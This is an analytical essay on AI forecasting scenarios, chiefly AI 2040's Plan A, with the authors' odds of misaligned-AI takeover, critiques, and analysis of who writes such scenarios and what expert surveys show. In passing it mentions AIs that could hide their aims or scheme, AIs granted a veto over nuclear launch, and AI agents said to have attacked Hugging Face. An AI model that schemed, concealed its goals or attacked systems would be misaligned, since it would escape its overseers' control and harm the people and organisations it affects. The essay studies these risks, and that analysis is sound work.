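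In 2040 the regulators decide that the AIs deserve trust. People hand over so much to them that humans could no longer shut them down, and the careful advance to superintelligence begins. In Alexander's account, elected leaders still make ordinary policy, while AIs have the final say over nuclear weapons and can refuse to launch them.

This last scene closely resembles the middle of *AI 2027*'s race ending, where people also trust AIs that they can no longer switch off, but in Plan A they have spent ten years checking. The blog Bayesian Investor noted in its review of Plan A that the tone suggests the handover will go well, although the authors seem careful about how much they claim.

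While writing *AI 2027*, the team tried and failed to find a robust happy ending once a hostile AI was already running the leading company. Plan A starts the rescue earlier and relaxes the rule that everyone must behave as the authors would expect. Alexander explains that America makes only good choices, while everyone else still behaves as expected, including by trying to cheat.

### The odds the authors give it

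Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, report that the authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does. The chance that the plan happens and avoids catastrophe is therefore between

0.05 × 0.85 ≈ 4% and 0.20 × 0.85 = 17%.

The range covers several authors, while the 15% is Kokotajlo's. By August, according to Lawfare's host, Kokotajlo had raised his estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18%. His own two figures then give about 15%.

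Avoiding catastrophe is also easier than reaching the ending in the story. In the comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's post *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, someone writing for the team gave the deal around a 50% chance of dissolving or seriously weakening before 2040. If that applies to the whole 5–20%, the chance of a deal that starts and lasts is 2.5–10%.

Lifland compared Plan A with the alternatives in a supplement to the scenario. The table takes the figures from Hamamoto's guide, which he wrote with help from AI but says a person checked against the originals. "Takeover" means a takeover by misaligned AI. The odds that each plan happens are given as the range of estimates from five of the authors, and the estimates in the last two columns are Lifland's alone.

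| Plan | What the United States does | Chance that it happens | Chance of avoiding a takeover | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China | 3–15% | 72% | 42% |
| B | Sabotages China's AI programme to gain time | 8–15% | 50% | 25% |
| C+ | Slows its own companies by regulation | 8–25% | 45% | 25% |
| C | Lets the leading company spend some of its lead on safety | 10–20% | 40% | 20% |
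| D | Races at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 25% | 10% |

The range for Plan A is a little lower here than in the interview, perhaps because the interview's figure also includes plans that resemble it. Kokotajlo's 15% for catastrophe looks low compared with the supplement, where the individual authors put the chance of a takeover under Plan A at 19–30%. He may not have counted takeovers that most people survive.

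Lifland has given no overall probability of a takeover, but the team's table allows a rough estimate. Taking the middle of each range as the chance of that plan, and ignoring futures outside the five, gives about a 61% chance of a takeover and a 20% chance of a great future. Plan A accounts for only about a fifth of the chance of a great future. Plan D, which the authors call "atrocious", accounts for almost exactly as much because it is about four times as likely. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact estimates, so these totals could easily be off by ten points or more.

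All five authors who gave odds consider Plan D the most likely course, so they didn't choose this ending as a prediction. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that it is still good to recommend the right thing to people who probably won't listen. The reason Alexander remembers best is that Plan A can serve as a minimum standard. A voter who hears a politician's proposal for AI can ask where it would eventually lead and whether that is better than Plan A.

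### The dates moved, but the fear did not

When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median year for AGI was 2028, and Hamamoto reports that the other authors' medians ranged from 2031 to 2035. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that his median rose as high as 2030 towards the end of 2025, then fell back to about 2028 by August 2026. He thought AGI would probably arrive by 2030, but probably not by the end of 2027.

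Forecasts began moving back toward earlier dates early in the year. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) tracks the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In about three months, Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. In August the AI Futures Project again reported slightly earlier dates, and said it was somewhat more confident in them because its model and evidence had improved.

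The team also estimated in August that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. In that story, superintelligence arrives 32 months after publication. At the slower pace, it would take about 36 to 46 months and arrive between the spring of 2028 and early 2029. This is only a rough estimate, because the ratio may change once AI does more of the research.

The 2040 in the new title is the year that the governments in the story choose. Without their deal, superintelligence would have come in 2030, which was Larsen's median and which Kokotajlo regards as rather late. The new title is as easy to misread as the old one, and someone who knew only the two titles might think the team had pushed back its forecast by 13 years.

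There is little sign that Kokotajlo's view of the risk changed when his dates did. In 2024 a newspaper reported his estimate as 70%. In the summer of 2026 he told Rodriguez that AIs would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions, and that he did not expect anyone to solve the problem in time. He told Lawfare that losing control was the most likely result of racing. These statements assume that present conditions continue, so they can't be compared directly with the 2024 figure, but they don't suggest that he has become more optimistic.

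Plan C is the best way to compare the authors, because all six estimated the chance of a takeover under it. Larsen and Kokotajlo said about 70%, Lifland and Dean about 50%, Halstead about a third and Greenblatt about 20%. Halstead and Greenblatt, the two newcomers, are the least worried, and their arrival may have made the group slightly more hopeful. But Larsen, who started and led the team's happiest story and had the last word on it, is one of the two most pessimistic authors.

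Kokotajlo became more hopeful about politics. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, he cut his estimate of the chance of Plan D from 30% to 20%. He was also encouraged when more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked for governments to be able to slow the technology down. The lower chance of Plan D would reduce his overall estimate of the risk only slightly, even though he puts the risk of a takeover under Plan D at about 90%. If three of the ten percentage points went to Plan A, with a 30% risk, and the other seven to plans as risky as Plan C, the total would fall by about three percentage points.

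### Would politicians see it this way?

The most common complaint is about the politicians in the story. One reader of the announcement argued that the authors assume political leaders will have adopted the AI safety field's way of thinking by 2028. A president who proposes Plan A must already believe that a race to superintelligence is under way and that AI policy is therefore a part of China policy. The reader thought most politicians saw the two as separate subjects, and would find superintelligence an absurd thing to campaign on. He or she also asked why an alarmed government wouldn't simply take over the companies. (In Plan B it more or less does, by merging the leading ones into a project under the president's control.)

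The authors don't seem to have answered that reader, but Kokotajlo addressed part of the problem on Lawfare when discussing a nearly opposite criticism. Richard Ngo, who helped improve Plan A as the team wrote it, thinks talk of a race with China strengthens a harmful idea, because a country that loses control of its AI hasn't won anything. Kokotajlo replied that Washington already thinks in terms of a race and the team wanted to start from there, but added that Ngo might be right.

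He also said he might regret that nothing important happens in the story until the deal with China. He now thinks serious domestic regulation is easier to get than a deal and would make one more likely, and the team published tentative proposals for it in August. If regulation came first, a president would no longer have to accept the whole theory at once. The assumption remains, though, because somebody still has to persuade China to slow down before superintelligence exists.

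Semafor said the plan read "a bit like a fairy tale" in which leaders put aside politics and greed. Kokotajlo answered that the team was aiming for careful analysis, and hoped that people with more political sense would make it persuasive. That is a fair description of the work, though making the plan persuasive is the hardest part.

China might also reject the deal. Zvi Mowshowitz collected objections from people who think Beijing might accept equality with the United States but never a treaty that fixed it in second place. The scenario includes such a treaty, which gives the United States 35% of computing power and robots, China 20% and the rest of the world 45%. Mowshowitz concedes that there may be no deal both sides would sign, but points out that many treaties looked impossible before they were signed. The authors answer that China is losing the race and fears what America would do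 with superintelligence, so it would be better off with even an unequal slowdown.

### Is it easy to write the ending you want?

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, thought the scenario showed that the safety field is a monoculture whose members all imagine the same sort of good future. He also disliked the method, because he thought an author can easily and quietly steer a scenario towards a chosen ending, and a mass of detail then makes the story look more coherent than it is.

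In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the team wrote that designing such a scenario is very difficult. They had often written up an idea they liked, found that it contradicted another part of the plan, and had to give up one or the other. They call this method "scenario scrutiny", and they think most AI policies would fail it.

The AI 2027 team abandoned a happy ending in 2025, which is good evidence that consistency limits what an honest author can write. But the team managed to write one once it assumed a wise American president, and internal consistency can't show that such a president is likely. Scenario scrutiny can show that a plan wouldn't work even if everyone tried it, but it is much less useful for predicting whether anyone will try.

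Krier and Ngo complained that readers can't easily tell which events the authors predict and which they only hope for. The team accepted this and pointed to a supplement that separates the two. Krier also feared that inspecting every data centre would give governments the tools for repression. The authors replied that the American government can already see into data centres, and that Plan A would let the public do so too. They rejected his claim that they propose a central planner, on the grounds that private companies still build the AI in the story.

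The economics drew some of the sharpest comments. Hamamoto quotes James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, who suspected that any supposedly realistic scenario with 50% growth in one year is "science fantasy". The authors admit that their figures are uncertain. Mowshowitz also thinks the growth is optimistic, but argues that slower growth would hardly change the advice.

Other critics thought the plan too weak. One of them also used a short scenario to make the case, in a reply to the AI Futures Project's announcement on the forum LessWrong. In it, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training method, and its AI seems to get subtly cleverer. The American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they were worried about an ocean data centre harming fish. By the time it has spoken to its Indian counterpart, companies elsewhere have copied the method.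 When signs appear that the new AIs may be more inclined to scheme, the president is busy with a war and an environmental conference, and nobody wants a confrontation over one ambiguous score.

The critic would rather destroy the factories and machines that make advanced chips, because governments are better at controlling physical objects than ideas. In a reply, the team called this "plausibly as good or better than Plan A". They also describe Plan S, an indefinite halt to frontier AI, and say it might be better than Plan A, which they recommend. They chose Plan A mainly because they expect a complete halt to break down within a decade or so, after which the race would resume with less safety research done.

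### Investors and an intergovernmental organisation

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he hoped more people would publish detailed scenarios, and welcomed one called "Europe 2031" that *AI 2027* had clearly inspired. Some of the new authors in 2026 came from well outside the safety field.

In February, Citrini Research, which sells investment research, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". The firm's founder, James van Geelen, and the technology investor Alap Shah wrote it as a market report dated June 2028. In the report, American unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its peak in October 2026.

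The AI in this story causes trouble by doing what its owners want. Companies replace office workers with AI and spend some of the savings on more AI. The workers they dismiss buy less, so other companies lose sales and cut their own costs in the same way. Output holds up for a while, but the machines producing it don't buy goods, services or homes as the workers did. The damage then spreads to lenders, first through loans to software companies that AI has undercut, and later through doubts about whether well-paid professionals can repay their mortgages.

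Van Geelen and Shah described their work as a scenario, not a prediction, and gave no probability. They said they wanted to explore a risk that others had neglected. The story stops mid-crisis, with the government still arguing about what to do, and the authors then remind readers that it is only February 2026 and there is time to prepare. It is a warning scenario about falling incomes and bad loans, as one would expect from people who advise investors.

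Shares in several companies that the report named, including DoorDash and American Express, fell on the next trading day, and financial journalists partly blamed the report. The fall shows that many investors read it, but is very little evidence about whether it is right. The trading firm Citadel Securities soon replied that job advertisements for software engineers were rising. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that office work is already collapsing, but it is weaker evidence about what will happen by 2028.

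Most office workers lose their jobs to AI in both Citrini's scenario and Plan A. The unemployment ruins the economy in Citrini's scenario, but people in Plan A become rich because the government collects the income from the machines and shares it out before demand collapses. Neither ending depends on how likely its authors think extinction is.

In July, five days after Plan A appeared, Masayoshi Son of the technology investor SoftBank presented his own optimistic vision of 2040. According to Hamamoto, Son expects AI to account for about 20% of the world economy by then, or roughly 7,000 trillion yen a year. SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest investors, so Son has an obvious reason to want others to believe him.

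The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises the governments of 38 mostly rich countries, published "Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030" in February. Its staff wrote four scenarios with the help of outside experts. AI progress either stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates. If it stalls, the AI of 2030 is not much better than that of the mid-2020s and still makes similar mistakes. If it accelerates, AI equals or surpasses people at most or all intellectual tasks by 2030.

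The OECD's authors concluded that the evidence made all four scenarios plausible. Like the British officials who wrote five futures for 2030, they did not choose between them. They described mainly what AI could do in 2030 and, unlike those officials, left out most of what people would do with it. The scenarios don't end with anyone dying, losing power or getting rich. Kokotajlo could accept the fourth as a fair account of 2030 and still expect a takeover to follow, and a reader who considers AI harmless could accept it just as easily.

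## The author pool in late 2026: employers, funders, countries and professions

Investors and an intergovernmental organisation began publishing AI scenarios in 2026, but people at AI safety organisations still write more of the best-known ones than any other group. The table lists 14 well-known works from 2019 to July 2026, with each author's main job at the time.

| Work | Named authors | Main job at publication |
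|---|---|---|
| What failure looks like (2019) | 1 | OpenAI |
| What 2026 looks like (2021) | 1 | Center on Long-Term Risk |
| It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World (2022) | 1 | Independent writer |
| Situational Awareness (2024) | 1 | His own investment firm |
| Machines of Loving Grace (2024) | 1 | Anthropic |
| How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years (2025) | 1 | Redwood Research |
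| A History of the Future, 2025-2040 (2025) | 1 | Independent writer |
| AI 2027 (2025) | 5 | AI Futures Project (4), independent blogger (1) |
| AI as Normal Technology (2025) | 2 | Princeton University |
| The Gentle Singularity (2025) | 1 | OpenAI |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies (2025) | 2 | MIRI |
| The future of AI (2025) | 4 | Centre for Future Generations |
| The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis (2026) | 2 | Citrini Research (1), technology investor (1) |
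| AI 2040: Plan A (2026) | 6 | AI Futures Project (5), Redwood Research (1) |

These works have 29 author credits between them but only 24 authors, because Daniel Kokotajlo worked on three of them and Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean on two each. The next table counts each person once, under the job they had when their latest listed work came out.

| Main job | People |
|---|---|
| AI safety or forecasting organisation | 9 |
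| Think tank | 4 |
| AI company | 3 |
| Investment or market research | 3 |
| Independent writer | 3 |
| University | 2 |

The nine people at safety organisations make up 38% of the authors and hold 14 of the 29 credits, or 48%.

At least five of the 24 authors had worked at OpenAI by the time they published: Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Paul Christiano and Kokotajlo. Together they wrote or helped write seven of the 14 works, though Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* before he joined OpenAI.

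Eighteen authors were based in the United States and four worked for the think tank in Brussels. The other two, Gwern Branwen and Rudolf Laine, published independently, so they aren't counted under an employer's country. Some authors work outside the country they come from. Aschenbrenner grew up in Germany, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor took their first degrees in India.

Training is harder to count because short biographies usually list jobs but not degrees. Computing and mathematics are common. Narayanan, Kapoor and Dean are computer scientists, and AI Futures Project describes Brendan Halstead as finishing a mathematics degree at MIT. But Amodei's doctorate is in physics, Kokotajlo left a philosophy PhD, Scott Alexander is a psychiatrist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky is self-taught.

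### How another list would change the count

The list is hand-picked and includes only works with named authors, which rules out the British government's five scenarios and the OECD's four. It also omits Jan Kulveit's paper on gradual disempowerment, because the paper describes a route to disaster without telling a story. "AI as Normal Technology" barely tells a story either, but the list includes it because no one else on the list expects AI to take decades to change the world.

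Choices like these matter a good deal. Without Kokotajlo's three works, 17 authors remain, and only three of them (18%) worked at safety organisations.

A list of scenarios by institutions might have almost no safety researchers among its authors. More than 300 members of two North American library associations helped shape *ARL CNI 2035 AI Scenarios* (2024). That is over ten times as many people as wrote the 14 works above. *AI National Security Scenarios* came out of a one-day exercise that CIGI, a Canadian think tank, ran in 2025 with the office that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. The trade-press article *Nextcontinent* (2026) introduces four AI scenarios from a global network of management consulting firms.

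Including more fiction would also change the mix of countries on the list. *AI 2041* (2021) contains ten stories about the near future by Kai-Fu Lee, who once ran Google's business in China, and the Chinese novelist Chen Qiufan. Adding it would give the list two authors from China, which several of the 14 works treat as America's rival and none describes from the inside.

So the count covers the scenarios that people worried about AI risk tend to read and argue about. Far more people have helped write AI scenarios than it includes, but most of their work reaches a smaller or more specialised audience.

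### Authors who review each other's work

Two of the most detailed scenario projects of 2025, *AI 2027* and the ten endings from the Brussels think tank CFG, had each other's authors as reviewers. AI Futures Project's *About Us* page on the *AI 2027* website thanks about 80 reviewers by name and says hundreds of people read the text. The 80 include Daan Juijn, who co-wrote CFG's ten endings, and Ryan Greenblatt, who later co-wrote *AI 2040*. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, CFG's account of its method, lists Kokotajlo and Lifland among the outside experts.

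The think tank also used *AI 2027*'s projections of computing power as an upper limit for most of its own yearly estimates, and it names *What 2026 looks like* as one of four earlier projects that influenced the design of its scenarios. If *AI 2027* overestimated how many chips the world can make, the error could carry over into a second set of scenarios that looks independent.

Some of these people also met regularly. In July 2024 Convergence Analysis, a research organisation that studies AI scenarios, set up the AI Scenarios Network for researchers from different organisations. The network had more than 30 members, according to the *Convergence 2024 Impact Review*. The Brussels researchers belonged to it and describe an informal study group whose members criticised each other's scenarios. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who has worked at Convergence Analysis, reviewed both *AI 2027* and the Brussels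 scenarios. Two of the CIGI staff behind the Canadian exercise also reviewed the Brussels scenarios, so a list of only institutional scenarios would still contain such links.

Reviewers don't necessarily agree with the scenarios they review. The 80 names include Gary Marcus, who later called *AI 2027*'s race ending a work of fiction, and Nuño Sempere, who thinks the field selectively collects arguments for catastrophe. Review can also make a scenario less one-sided. For example, outside comments persuaded the Brussels team to add a second ending to its arms-race scenario.

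Outsiders usually arrive after the authors have settled the premises. The AI Futures Project has run its tabletop exercise more than 30 times, with players including congressional staff, journalists and researchers from AI companies. The exercise begins in April 2027 of the scenario, after an American company has built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. Players can decide what happens next, but they can't change when the coder was built. When Convergence Analysis brought 25 economists, policy experts and forecasters to Boston in October 2024, they worked from three scenarios about how AI would develop. Participants who doubted all three could say so informally, but the exercises were about the scenarios' consequences.

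### A few funders

The AI Futures Project gets most of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor. In 2025 the fund made recommendations on behalf of a single person, Jaan Tallinn, one of the first engineers at Skype.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows how many scenario authors and their colleagues depend partly on Jaan Tallinn's money. The AI Futures Project received the largest recommendation on the published list, $2.035 million. MIRI was recommended $1.607 million, Kulveit's research group $706,000, and the Center on Long-Term Risk, where Kokotajlo worked in 2021, $200,000. Lightcone Infrastructure, which built the *AI 2027* website, was recommended $1.311 million. Some of this money depended on other donors also giving, including about $1.4 million of MIRI's recommendation and $500,000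 of the AI Futures Project's.

Convergence Analysis has similar backers. It raised about $800,000 in 2024, more than half of it from FLI ($357,000) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund ($87,000). These two funders are linked, because Tallinn also helped found FLI. Convergence Analysis wanted to hire a fundraiser who could find donors outside the usual circle of people concerned about existential risk.

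Some of the people who evaluate the fund's applications also belong to this circle. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and his MIRI colleague Malo Bourgon, who had reviewed *AI 2027*, were two of the six evaluators on the fund's main track in 2025. That track accounted for three quarters of the money recommended for the AI Futures Project. The fund publishes totals by track, not by evaluator, so outsiders can't tell whether either man supported the project. Nearly all of the money recommended for MIRI came from a track on which neither man sat.

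A separate panel of three, which assessed applications with fairness in mind, recommended no funding for either organisation. The donor might have funded different authors if other people had evaluated the applications.

None of this shows that donors choose the endings. The AI Futures Project wrote one scenario in which everyone dies and another in which nearly everyone gets rich, and a donor is unlikely to have asked for both. Funding probably matters more earlier, because it affects who can afford to spend a year on a scenario. A donor who worries about extinction will tend to fund people who share that worry, and their scenarios will reflect it without any pressure from the donor.

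### How many opinions are 14 texts worth?

Suppose 14 people estimate the year AGI will arrive, all with equal skill. If their errors are independent, the errors partly cancel out, and the average of the 14 estimates has one fourteenth of the variance (the average squared error) of a single estimate.

Authors who read the same studies, comment on each other's drafts and borrow each other's projections will also share some errors, and averaging does nothing to those. If the shared part accounts for 30% of the variance, the variance of the average is

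0.30 + 0.70/14 = 0.35

of a single author's. Three fully independent people would do slightly better, at 0.33, so in this example the 14 estimates are worth a little less than three. Recruiting more authors from the same pool hardly helps. With 100 of them the figure is 0.307, which is still worth only slightly more than three independent opinions.

The 30% is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real figure, which would also differ between pairs of authors. *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* share four authors and much of their reasoning. Citrini's report on falling incomes and bad loans probably shares little with Yudkowsky and Soares's book beyond the news of 2025.

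Agreement among authors in this pool is not a bad sign in itself, since well-informed people often agree because they are right. The authors also disagree about plenty. In *AI 2040*, the six authors' estimates of the chance of an AI takeover under one of their plans range from 20% to 70%. But many of the safety researchers share premises, especially that AI will greatly speed up AI research and that a dangerous AI could hide its aims. Eight scenarios with these premises mostly repeat the same few arguments, so a reader would do better to check the arguments than to count the scenarios.

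Agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from people who otherwise disagree. Marcus and Max Harms of MIRI, for example, have very different views of the risk, but both thought *AI 2027* moved too fast.

### Why so few people write one

A detailed scenario takes a lot of work. In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo guesses that *What 2026 looks like* took him about two months at half time, or one month of full-time work. He says *AI 2027* took roughly five people working full time for over half a year, or at least 30 months of work. Lifland told AXRP that only three of the five worked full time, but over a longer period, so the total may be similar. The AI Futures Project says the next scenario took up most of the team's time for a year.

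Convergence Analysis spent about $85,000 per person on salaries and related costs in 2024. At that rate, 30 months of work would cost a little over $200,000. Few people can give up that much time without a grant or an employer who wants the result.

Reviewing scenarios also takes time. The Brussels project ran from August 2024 to April 2025, and some invited experts could not take part at first or dropped out of some of the work because it took too long. Busy people with no particular stake in the subject are presumably the first to drop out.

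Kokotajlo thinks most of the people who could write a good scenario are busy building AI or trying to make it safe. Some may also be unable to publish. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that OpenAI hired him about a year after *What 2026 looks like*, and that he could not speculate freely in public while he worked there. The promised sequel did not appear in those years. His job did include scenario planning, and he told Jasmine Sun that he had written a scenario at OpenAI that was never made public. While working on it, he realised that companies that fall behind in the race would gain a reason to call for safety rules.

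The 14 works fit this explanation. Since 2023, the only listed authors to publish while working for an AI company were Altman and Amodei, chief executives who need nobody's permission. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo published after leaving OpenAI, and both had fallen out with it. Other companies probably have staff who write scenarios for internal use, in which case the public mostly sees what company bosses and critics write.

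The AI 2027 team tried to attract more authors by offering $2,500 for any high-quality alternative scenario. It named three existing works that would have qualified: Joshua Clymer's takeover story, Laine's history of the future and a piece called "AI and Leviathan". Kokotajlo told Sun that the team's scenario contest drew only about 15 people and that most of the entries were very low quality.

That was his own judgement of his rivals' work, and he may have been looking for something like *AI 2027*. But the prize was also small, at a little over 1% of the cost of *AI 2027*, or about ten days' work at Convergence Analysis's rates. FLI's worldbuilding contest in 2022 offered $100,000 in prizes and attracted 144 teams. It asked for a different kind of work and had a larger organisation behind it, so the money can't explain the whole gap. Even so, 15 entries are poor evidence that hardly anyone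 outside the field could write a good scenario, because the low number may only reflect how few people will do months of work for a chance at ten days' pay.

### Professions and places

None of the 24 authors was working mainly as a trade unionist, lawyer, soldier, diplomat or member of the clergy. Alexander is the only doctor known to be among them, and he mostly rewrote other people's text. None of the 24 was based in Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

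These gaps are in a short list of English-language works, so they don't prove that nobody in these groups has written a scenario. The three people from Nairobi who reached the final of FLI's contest did. Armed forces have used scenarios and war games for generations, and have good reasons to keep some of them secret. A union's paper on automation or a study of AI by a bishops' conference might contain a scenario without using the word, and would probably never be mentioned on the forums where people discuss *AI 2027*.

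The list also includes few women. Apart from the four authors from the Brussels think tank, all appear to be men. Many people in AI safety come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In the EA Survey, which the research group Rethink Priorities runs, roughly two thirds or more of respondents have been men over several years. The typical respondent is in their late twenties, and about half live in the United States or Britain. Most respondents don't work on AI, and they may not be typical of the movement, so the survey is only a rough guide to the wider group that scenario authors come from.

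Organisations in the field have tried to widen the range of expertise, but mostly within limits. Convergence Analysis described its first team of ten as interdisciplinary, listing AI alignment, ethics, AI governance, hardware, computer science, philosophy and mathematics. The Brussels think tank invited experts from universities, civil society and government, but excluded anyone directly employed by industry to avoid commercial influence. It aimed for a mix of regions and outlooks, but conceded that some perspectives might still be underrepresented.

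An author's profession can affect which parts of a scenario rest on research. *AI 2027* comes with long forecasts of computing power and of how quickly AI will learn to write software, subjects its authors know well, but nothing similar for politics. Kokotajlo told Sun that the team had consulted think-tank staff, congressional staffers and AI policy people in Washington, and that nobody knew what would happen. The team went with its best guess, which included JD Vance winning the 2028 election, a prediction in which Kokotajlo has no confidence at all. An earlier draft assumed that SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful AI models, would become law. When it didn't, the team changed the story to one with practically no meaningful regulation.

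Philip Tetlock found that political experts are often poor forecasters, so more of them might not have predicted the election any better, but they might have raised different questions. In *AI 2027*, a committee of ten decides the fate of humanity by a narrow vote. A constitutional lawyer would want to know who gave the committee that power, and a union official might ask what the data centre staff were doing at the time.

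## What people outside the author pool expect

Nobody seems to have surveyed scenario authors as a group, so a comparison with everyone else has to start with a survey of similar people. The closest is a February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders.

### The people most likely to write scenarios

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports the answers of 59 people who attended the 2026 Summit on Existential Security and agreed to publication. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the summit, a small event for leaders in the field. The organisers asked for "the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median answer was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, so only about a quarter of respondents put the probability at 50% or more. The highest answer was 95%, below the 99.5% reported for Eliezer Yudkowsky.

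Respondents interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One put the chance of extinction itself below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another would not count it as disempowerment if people deliberately handed power to a successor species that kept many human values, roughly the ending Hans Moravec welcomed in 1988.

Their median year for AGI was 2033, and nobody gave a year later than 2045. AGI here meant AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including manual work, and some respondents said they would have given earlier dates for computer work alone. People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25. Timelines therefore account for about 6% of the variation in p(doom) (0.25²), so they predict it poorly even within this group.

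Several commenters on the results objected to the guest list. One complained that the organisers had invited people who largely shared a set of ideas, recommended memos by the best-known of them, and then polled the guests. He guessed that the guests represented about 30% of the thinking on existential risk. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before they read the memos. Another commenter named groups with their own views, including MIRI, PauseAI and academic machine learning researchers, and doubted that the strongest critics of the consensus from those groups had attended. A third pointed out that people who think AGI is far away seldom become AI safety leaders. The 25% is therefore a rough guide to the author pool, and it could be too low for authors from MIRI and too high for those who write for think tanks.

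### Researchers who publish on AI

In October 2023, AI Impacts put similar questions to a much larger group, researchers who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them took part (a 15% response rate). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of 5% for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes from very advanced AI more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction.

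The answers depended heavily on the wording. AI Impacts asked some respondents, chosen at random, for the chance that human *inability to control* AI would cause extinction or disempowerment. This is only one way AI could cause either outcome, so the answers should have been lower than those to the general question, but the median was 10%, twice the median for the general question.

Dates varied even more with how the question was asked. Respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, but the date for every *occupation* was 2116. The 69-year gap is hard to explain, since machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. AI Impacts also asked for dates in two ways. People asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while people asked for the chance by fixed years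 gave answers that implied 34 years.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian outlet Portfolio, the median risk had doubled to 10%. The article says 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. The date for all tasks had moved to 2042, and the date for all occupations to 2098.

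Only about 10% of the people invited to the 2024 survey replied, so the results could be very biased. If everyone who didn't reply would have put the risk below 10%, then about 5% of all those invited would put it at 10% or more. If they would all have put it at 10% or more, the share would be about 95%. The survey is therefore useful only if the people who replied resemble those who didn't.

Grace and colleagues tried to limit self-selection in their 2023 survey by paying participants and saying little about the topic in the invitation. They found that most groups responded at similar rates. Only about 10% of respondents had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, so campaigners do not seem to have dominated the survey. But this also means that most respondents were estimating the probability of something they had not thought about much. Those who had thought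 about it more gave higher estimates of risk.

Some researchers distrust the survey anyway. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says he read the questions and declined to answer. He thought many of them were written from the point of view of people who already believe in existential risk, and he objected that respondents had to assume in some questions that someone will build machines better than humans at everything. Refusals like his can leave sceptics out of such a survey. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply, but seniority made little difference to respondents' estimates of extremely bad outcomes.

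Other critics pointed to the survey's funders, which include Open Philanthropy, a large donor to AI safety work, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also pays for much of the AI Futures Project's work. Grace and colleagues thank Daniel Kokotajlo, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ryan Greenblatt, among many others, for their help, so people inside the author pool contributed to the best-known survey of people outside it. Grace answered that opinions at AI Impacts vary more than outsiders think, and that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments *against* expecting extinction. Her critics did not accuse anyone of changing the answers, but their complaint about the questions matters because wording affects how people answer.

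A different bias may affect the dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about what AI can do. But the 2024 survey probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less than they used to.

The views of company researchers are known mostly from interviews. Smartmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes twelve interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published in 2026. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50%. Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts and that those with something to say were the most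 likely to agree to an interview.

More recent surveys of researchers are small. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports on an online survey of 103 researchers that Cybernews ran in October 2026, after a summer of alarming incidents. Of these researchers, 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run and 29% expected it to be bad. More than a fifth thought AGI already existed, while 52% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to cover the same survey, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35% preferred slower progress. Opinion may well have shifted, but the two surveys used different questions and samples, so they can't show by how much.

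### Does knowing the arguments make people worried?

Scenario authors usually know the AI safety literature well, but most AI researchers don't. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines whether this helps explain their different views. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and got 111 responses.

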